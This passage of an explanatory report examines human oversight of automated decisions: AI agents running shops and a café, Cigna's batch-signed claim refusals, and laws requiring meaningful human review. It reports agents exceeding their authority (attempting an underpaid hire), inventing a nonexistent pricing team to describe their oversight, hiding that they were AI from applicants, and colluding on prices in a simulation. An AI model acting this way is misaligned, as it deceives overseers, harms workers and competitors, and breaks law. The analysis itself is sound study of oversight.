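At the time, people still had to catch some mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the AI agents Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead. The contract covered only 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, but a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Another employee happened to know this and told the agents, which cancelled the deal.

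Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. When an employee claimed, without evidence, that colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

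These rescues depended on many attentive people. An ordinary office might have had nobody who knew about onion futures, but few ordinary customers would have proposed the contract. Many of the people using these machines worked in AI and tried to fool the agents several times a day, so the trials were harsher than normal business. Journalists were even harsher. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an agent in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock.

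The companies also had people approve or carry out certain actions. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it had to check with a person before every purchase. At Andon Labs, a human reviewer stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license new algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million. Andon Labs staff also handled refunds by hand. When they did not respond for more than half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with references to a "nuclear" payment crisis.

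An agent may also invent human checks. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson asked an agent who made sure its prices were fair. It described a nonexistent pricing team that reviewed every change, then made up names for the team's four members.

### A boutique with an AI manager

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Unlike Claudius, Luna can make everyday purchases without waiting for a person.

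Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to Blooloop, which quotes Andon Labs' launch post. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, summarising a Bloomberg article, reports that Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs the workers and sorts out their pay if Luna, the AI agent, cancels a shift. Luna at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends, but changed this after discussing it with the team.

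In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name on the shop's own site, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to ask "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This is an agent's account of its own supervision, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Luna decides when to involve people, and they may not hear about a problem that it has failed to recognise.

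The financial results are poor. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $133 a day, while Luna had estimated in the spring that it needed about $500 a day to break even. The AI itself had also cost about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a history book that normally costs $25.

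The true loss is probably well above the $40,000 missing from the budget. Five months' rent cost $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, for a total of $57,500. That would have left only about $2,500 of the budget and sales for wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately. The time its staff spent supervising Luna adds to the loss.

### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) points out in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs' staff prompted it to search its records for policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

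The worker had also broken other rules by leaving the shop unattended, taking the company credit card home and throwing away good stock, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*. Andon Labs' engineers still had to raise the matter several times before the agent concluded that the worker's conduct justified dismissal.

The dismissal is weak evidence that an AI can manage staff by itself, because people noticed the problem, raised it, checked the answer and acted on it. They may also have influenced the answer, since these models tend to agree with the user, and asking whether somebody is still a good fit can suggest that they aren't. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. To rule out this influence, Andon Labs would also need to replay the case with a neutral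 request, such as a monthly review of all staff.

Andon Labs has software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Such software is better at catching forbidden actions than failures to act. The manager of the light-bulb shop also had difficulty noticing when the software there failed to propose an order.

A newer model did not fix the problem either. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned it of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue". Across all staff, etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning. It also reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees watched out for it themselves.

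Leniency was pleasant for the staff, and Petersson sees the friendliness as a good thing. He also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Telling an agent to make a profit does not settle how much profit to give up for kinder management, so somebody has to decide that.

### A café without a stove

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS covered the early weeks under an optimistic headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left in the budget.

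Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. Willison (2026), a blogger who quotes Andon Labs' account, also reports that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

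An approval step at Andon Labs' office might not have stopped the egg order, because the approver would have had to remember that the café had no stove. The baristas knew this, but apparently nobody asked them before the order went out. They had the information and skill to prevent the mistake but lacked the authority. Letting a barista veto food orders would take almost no effort.

Willison also criticises such experiments for burdening outsiders, such as the police and suppliers who have to deal with the agent. Unlike the baristas, who chose to work for an AI manager, a supplier who spends an hour sorting out a strange order did not agree to take part.

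### Simulated shops

Models have made faster progress in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI, this version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, which are similar to the problems that the agents of 2025 could not handle.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

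Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States, so a business that makes money this way may be breaking the law. An agent that is better at running a shop can therefore create work for its supervisor. Claudius's worst deals showed up as losses, but price-fixing would look like a success to an owner who checked only the accounts.

### The tasks left to people

In a Fortune article (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers". His co-founder Axel Backlund says people always oversee high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal. The record of the trials is closer to Backlund's description.

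| Task | Office fridges | Shop and café | Could a more capable model take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | The companies asked for a profit | Andon Labs asked for a profitable business | It could suggest aims, but the owners choose what to risk their money on |
| Supplying money | A starting balance | A budget and a lease | Partly, once the business earns a profit |
| Legal identity | The companies behind the trial | Andon Labs holds the leases | No, because an agent cannot sign a lease in its own name |
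| Physical work | Restocking and deliveries | Making coffee, serving, restocking | Not without robots |
| Approving purchases | Required for Claudius | Not required for everyday ones | Yes, and Luna already has |
| Refusing bad or illegal deals | Onions, the $10 guard, the $1 Cybertruck | Breaches of labour law | Mostly |
| Noticing what the agent neglects | Discounts that kept coming back | An employee's lateness | Probably, with better memory |
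| Ending the trial | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | It could recommend closing, but the owner needs the power to close it anyway |

Refusing bad deals is the task models seem most likely to take over soon. A current model may well recognise that it should refuse an onion futures contract, and a check of costs before every sale would have stopped the Cybertruck deal. Noticing neglected problems may take longer, because the agent has to look for things nobody has asked about. A weekly review of attendance, prices and stock would help, and a person could set one up today.

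Better models would not change who owns the business. If Luna lost the rest of its budget, Andon Labs would still owe the rent until 2029, so the company has a reason to keep the power to close the shop. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that it had seen no agent refuse to be shut down. That is reassuring, but those agents ran vending machines that made no meaningful profit, and stopping them cost almost nothing.

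## Insurance claims and credit scores: the law requires a person

Andon Labs could decide how closely to supervise Luna. Health insurers have less freedom when they refuse to pay for a patient's treatment, because many American states require a doctor or other clinician to review the refusal. European law restricts the decisions software can make about people on its own. Both kinds of rule are based on the assumption that a person's involvement makes a difference, but the best-known case in American health insurance gives reason to doubt it.

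### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the American insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Software compares claims with Cigna's list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses, and flags mismatches. A company doctor, called a medical director, then signs the refusals in batches. Former employees said that the doctors never opened the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 refusals at a time took only 10 seconds.

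According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

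The system saved Cigna money only because doctors signed refusals in almost no time, without reviewing the claims. An ordinary refusal can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the system's list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each refusal.

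### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give details. According to Cigna, PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra even when it refuses a claim, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

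Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Their health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its PxDx system met this condition because its doctors controlled it. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed the patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in their interests.

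The ruling decided whether the case could continue, so it did not settle how PxDx worked. Drozd also found that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over the system, because Cigna had evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients amend them.

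At the end of October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

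### What American states now require

State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in insurance coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), but the rules differ in how much they require the person to do.

| State | Rule for refusing a claim as medically unnecessary | Would a PxDx signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
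| Nebraska | AI cannot be the sole basis | Arguably, since the insurer could call the doctor's approval a second basis |
| California | A licensed clinician must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Arizona | The medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent judgment | No |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the decision "wholly or partly" | Probably not, since the software picked the claims to refuse |

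The summaries of the Nebraska and Texas laws come from the American Medical Association (AMA). Cigna's statement that PxDx is not AI might help it under a law like Nebraska's. It would not help in California, where the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, does not mention software. It forbids the doctor from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source", so the type of technology an insurer uses makes no difference.

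Seven more states passed laws in 2026. Those in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah. The Illinois law takes effect in 2028 and covers insurers that change a doctor's billing code to a cheaper one.

These laws leave out many patients. States generally cannot regulate the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through their jobs. Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, follows federal rules, which since 2024 have required a clinician to review refusals. KFF Health News reports that the Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. Arizona's law may be less exposed to such limits because it regulates what the doctor does.

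Strict rules could also reduce the number of claims that people review. If Cigna has to spend $200 on a doctor's time to save $135, it is better off paying the claim, as it did before PxDx. Iowa explicitly lets AI handle the initial review of a request and restricts only its use for refusals. In such states, software may end up approving most small claims while doctors read the few expensive enough to dispute. Patients would probably welcome that, although everyone's premiums would pay for some unnecessary tests.

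### When a credit score counts as the decision

European law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

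Lenders seemed able to avoid this requirement easily, because a credit agency supplies the score and somebody at the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and maintained that the bank had made the decision.

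The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. TLT, a British law firm, explains that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know that logic.

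Under the judgment, the power to overrule a score has no legal effect if it goes unused. A loan officer may have full authority to approve people with poor scores, but if she almost never does, the score counts as the decision. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores and another refuses 60, the judgment clearly covers the first, but whether it covers the second is debatable.

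How often people follow a machine is also an imperfect test, because a careful officer would nearly always agree with a score that was nearly always right. To tell a careful officer from a careless one, somebody has to look at the cases where the score was wrong. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' lending experiment would have easily passed a test based on how often they followed the machine, since they often departed from its recommended limits.

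The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides a valid exemption, according to the law firm Michalsons. Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their final negotiating position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. Until Parliament and the member states reach a deal, the existing text applies.

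### Three tests of real involvement

If a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, companies have an incentive to add a person who does nothing. Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by European data protection authorities in the Article 29 Working Party, a company cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, restates this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

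Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act requires companies to consider how far the decision relied on profiling when judging whether involvement was meaningful, and lets ministers specify what counts, but gives little other guidance. It also loosens the rules on automated decisions, so a company may make most of them as long as it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted.

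California's privacy regulator wrote the most detailed of the three tests. Businesses already using such systems must follow it from 1 January 2027. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the company generally has to let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

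The three tests differ in which of the four conditions for a meaningful role they cover.

| Test | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | All the relevant data | Not mentioned | Competence to change the decision | Required |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Required |

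None of them mentions time, although too little time was the clearest problem at Cigna. A requirement to read all the relevant data arguably implies enough time to do it, but a company can write a policy that repeats every word of the EU test and then give each reviewer 400 cases a day, and an inspector who read only the policy would find nothing wrong.

Neither the EU nor the UK test applies to an American insurer's domestic claims, and California's privacy law largely exempts medical information that other laws protect. PxDx is still a useful case to apply the tests to. The doctors' role was nominal if the former employees' account is accurate, because they had the skill but neither the patient's file nor the time to read it. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they lacked formal authority to refuse to sign.

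PxDx would fail the EU and Californian tests because the doctors did not look at the relevant information. It would very probably fail the British test too, but the Act would give a judge little help in explaining why. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which gave them little reason to slow down.

Regulators know that their tests are incomplete. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined the term. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions (EDPS, 2025). This standard is harder to fake than a list of the reviewer's attributes, but it requires somebody to measure the quality of the decisions.

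The same report describes advisers who had the authority to override a system's classifications. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so.

### Rules for the people who oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

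The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for credit and employment systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a European who is refused because of a credit score has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

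Article 14 would probably not have covered PxDx even in Europe. For private health insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing but not the payment of claims. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, and PxDx compares claims with a list that Cigna's staff wrote. A patient cannot tell whether a refusal came from a neural network or a list, and has the same reasons in either case to want a person to read the file.

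The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

The directive also requires platforms to assign enough staff to oversight, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring that overseers have enough time. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and their employer may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

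Even this leaves a gap, because a manager who closes 50 riders' accounts with one click is still a human making a decision. The written reasons and the two-week review protect riders better than the click does, because the platform has to produce something a rider can dispute.

### Does the rule protect the system or the public?

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies, he argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since they follow an algorithm's wrong advice, reject its right advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. In his view, such policies therefore give false reassurance, because an agency can buy a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and blame that reviewer when something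 goes wrong.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the case and reject it.

PxDx fits the argument well. Van Terheyden's refusal came in a letter signed by a doctor, which made a mismatch on a list look like a medical opinion. As a physician, he found the wording suspiciously vague, but most patients have no medical training and would have taken the signature to mean that a doctor had considered their case.

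The same case provides the best reply. The patients could sue because their plans promised that a medical director would decide. If the plans had said that software would check claims against a list, Cigna would have kept its word, and there would have been no button for Drozd to object to. A requirement that companies first satisfy with a rubber stamp can become enforceable later. But the patients learned about the practice from leaked documents, so the remedy depended on luck, and it came years after the bills.

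Green's evidence also comes largely from people working in poor conditions for the task, so it does not prove that a reviewer with the file, half an hour and no quota would do equally badly. His proposal allows for this, since an agency could use human reviewers if it showed that they catch errors. From a legal perspective, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works.

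The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned about the reviewer. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, although a light on their panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

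Insurance rules offer some support for her view. California requires insurers that refuse treatment to give the treating doctor, in the refusal letter, the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This helps a doctor who wants to contest the refusal, but it also puts one employee's name on a decision that may have depended more on the company's software and targets than on that employee's judgment.

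The pressure can also come from the employer. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days its algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, so they were formally in the loop but could be punished for using their judgment. The Platform Work Directive tries to protect its overseers from this situation.

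But blame does not always stay with people low in an organisation. ProPublica named four Cigna doctors, yet the patients are suing the company. Somebody with legal powers can also start with a named person and trace responsibility to those higher up. Elish's argument is strongest where no court or regulator does this.

### What happens when somebody looks again

Appeals are the best available evidence that human review can change outcomes. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

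A second look therefore matters a great deal to the people who get one. Unlike someone signing off on a PxDx denial, the reviewer of an appeal has a specific objection to answer, and often has records that the insurer lacked the first time. Some reversals therefore correct missing paperwork, and don't prove that the first decision was careless.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the 2.8 million refusals that nobody challenged should be well below 80%. But even if only one in five of them was wrong, insurers would have wrongly refused about 560,000 requests, nearly twice as many as were overturned on appeal.

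Some figures are much weaker. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the naviHealth algorithm alleges that 90% of its appealed refusals were reversed, and people now quote this as a 90% error rate. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the 90% applies to about two of every 1,000 refusals.

Cigna also expected few appeals, estimating in one document that 5% of people would challenge a PxDx refusal. Most of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, which many patients will pay to avoid the trouble of appealing. ProPublica reported that in 2023 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna, citing a reversal rate of about 80% for appeals in Medicare Advantage. She argued that if Cigna's rate was similar, its customers were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

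A right of appeal works for those who use it, but an insurer that knows 95% of people won't appeal has little reason to get the first decision right. Some states now require data on refusals. Utah requires insurers to publish their approval and refusal statistics, Maryland requires quarterly reports of refusals, and Washington, according to RISE, will collect annual figures on refusals made with the help of AI. These counts would show whether an insurer suddenly refused more claims, but not how many refusals were wrong.

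Regulators could estimate how often refusals are wrong by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample, including those nobody appealed. With 300 cases and an error rate of around 15%, the estimate would be accurate to about four percentage points. At 20 minutes a case, the work would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 refusals.

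## Can the human role be removed? The cases compared

Cigna's doctors and Amazon's network engineers were both responsible for what software had done, but the doctors spent about a second on each claim, while the engineers spent most of a night and the next day on one failure. The eight cases differ just as much in what people could see and undo, and in whether anyone checked that those people had helped.

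| Case | What the person does | Time available | What the person sees | Can people reverse the action? | Did the person improve the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Finds the faulty device and isolates it | Minutes | Ranked suspects, alerts, extra measurements | Usually | Unknown; the tests timed engineers but did not score their accuracy |
| Security monitoring | Judges the alerts that software passes on | About 8 to 21 minutes an alert in one study | Logs and an AI's draft report, but not the alerts that software closed | A locked account, yes; stolen data, no | Probably, through local knowledge, but nobody rechecked the verdicts |
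| Telecom networks | Sets targets and handles exceptions | None before an automatic repair | Results, and diagnoses of exceptions | Mostly, but not a missed emergency call | Unknown |
| AWS outage | Repairs the automation | Hours, with customers offline | Hundreds of alarms, through partly broken tools | Mostly | Yes; the software could not recover alone |
| Amazon's coding tools | Approves a change | Often seconds | A command, a plan or new code | Often, but one repair took 13 hours | Little, in Anthropic's test of single commands |
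| Retailers and lenders | Replaces a price, order or credit limit | Rarely the main limit | A recommended number, plus private knowledge | Prices, yes; loans and house purchases, hardly | Sometimes; overrides helped on growing products and hurt on mature ones |
| Shops run by AI | Stops bad deals and notices neglect | Hours or days | Messages, accounts, the shop itself | Usually, if somebody notices | Yes, in several incidents |
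| Insurance refusals | Signs a refusal or hears an appeal | 1.2 seconds to sign at Cigna | A mismatch on a list, or the file on appeal | Yes, if the patient appeals | Not by signing; often on appeal |

Solid evidence in the last column is rare. Retailers and lenders have run randomised experiments, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones. Most of the other evidence comes from incidents in which somebody stopped a bad deal or repaired a broken system. These incidents show that people sometimes help, but nobody counted how often people made things worse.

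### What separates a meaningful role from a nominal one

Whether a person is in the loop predicts little about their influence. Cigna's doctors signed every refusal, but their signatures apparently changed nothing. The telecom engineer who values coverage of a valley road at $5 a night takes no part in the nightly decisions, but the value she set determines whether the road has a signal.

People helped most when they knew something the software didn't and could act on it in time. Analysts at a university knew that students often make their own computers reachable from the internet, and an Anthropic employee had heard of the ban on onion futures. Zillow's analysts and the baristas in Stockholm also knew better than the software but had no power over the price or the order, and the doctors at Cigna lacked time.

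*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the stricter condition that the person have an independent basis for judgment. A reviewer who reads only an agent's account of its work may have plenty of information, but she will inherit any mistake the agent made. Checking the result herself would give her a second source.

Even people with time, authority and independent evidence can fail to correct a machine's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, test it and take as long as they liked, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults.

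They went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined something the task made risky in only 40. They produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases and understood it in 30. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

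Participants who missed a fault rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to check their work. Those who found the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, although part of the difference may be time spent on the repair. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

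### Three different claims

People who say that the human role cannot be removed may mean any of three things:

- **The decision claim:** a person must take part in each decision.
- **The supervision claim:** a person must watch over a whole class of decisions, with the power to step in, change the rules or stop the system.
- **The ownership claim:** people must set the goals and answer for the results.

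"Cannot" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system without people would not work, or that it would work but nobody should allow it.

The claim that a human must make the decision is already false in general. Alibaba's software repairs more than 2,000 anomalies a week without human approval, and T-Mobile's network made 30,000 antenna adjustments during one storm. The claim could still hold for particular kinds of decision, either because people decide better or because the person affected is entitled to have a human decide.

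### Who should have the final say?

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a company that has to give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The company does not know which of several projects are good. The project that is best for the company earns it *B*, while the employee's favourite earns it only a fraction *α* of that.

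The AI works out which project is which with probability *E* and then picks the company's best one. The employee works it out with probability *e*, which depends on her effort, and picks her favourite. If whoever has the final say has learned nothing, they accept the other's recommendation. The company's expected profit is therefore:

AI decides: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Employee decides: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

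The employee's effort depends on who decides. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, so she has less reason to try as the AI improves. If she has the final say, she works at least as hard as when the AI decides, but she still has some reason to relax when the AI is good because she can fall back on its choice.

Suppose the best project earns $100 and her favourite earns $90, and that she values the company's best project half as much as her own favourite. With one simple formula for the cost of effort, the model gives these results:

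| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that she learns the answer if she decides | Profit if she decides | Chance that she learns the answer if the AI decides | Profit if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | $90.0 | – | – |
| 50% | 75% | $80.0 | 50% | $72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | $86.0 | 20% | $83.6 |
| 95% | 53% | $92.4 | 5% | $95.2 |

This company is worse off with an AI that is right 80% of the time than with no AI, whether the AI or the employee decides. At 95%, the AI should decide, and the employee becomes a backup who is rarely ready to step in. The example favors people because it assumes that an employee working alone always finds the answer. The model also leaves out other ways to motivate her, such as bonuses.

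There is some evidence that people make less effort when the AI is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Athey and colleagues show that a company may sometimes profit from using a worse AI than it could. Planting test errors, as a security operations centre (SOC) can do with its alerts, might keep people attentive without making the real advice worse.

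Athey and colleagues conclude from their model that a company would give a perfect AI the final say, which counts against the decision claim. The model cannot test the ownership claim, because they assume that there is a company whose profit defines the best project.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A stronger objection to keeping a person in every decision is that it can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used 420 papers on generative AI to update their earlier review of experiments. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier review.

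A reviewer fixes some errors and introduces others. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

The same reviewer helps the weaker system and harms the better one. She breaks even when the system's error rate is about 2.4%. Below that, the company should stop reviewing every case, unless the errors she fixes are much more serious than the ones she adds.

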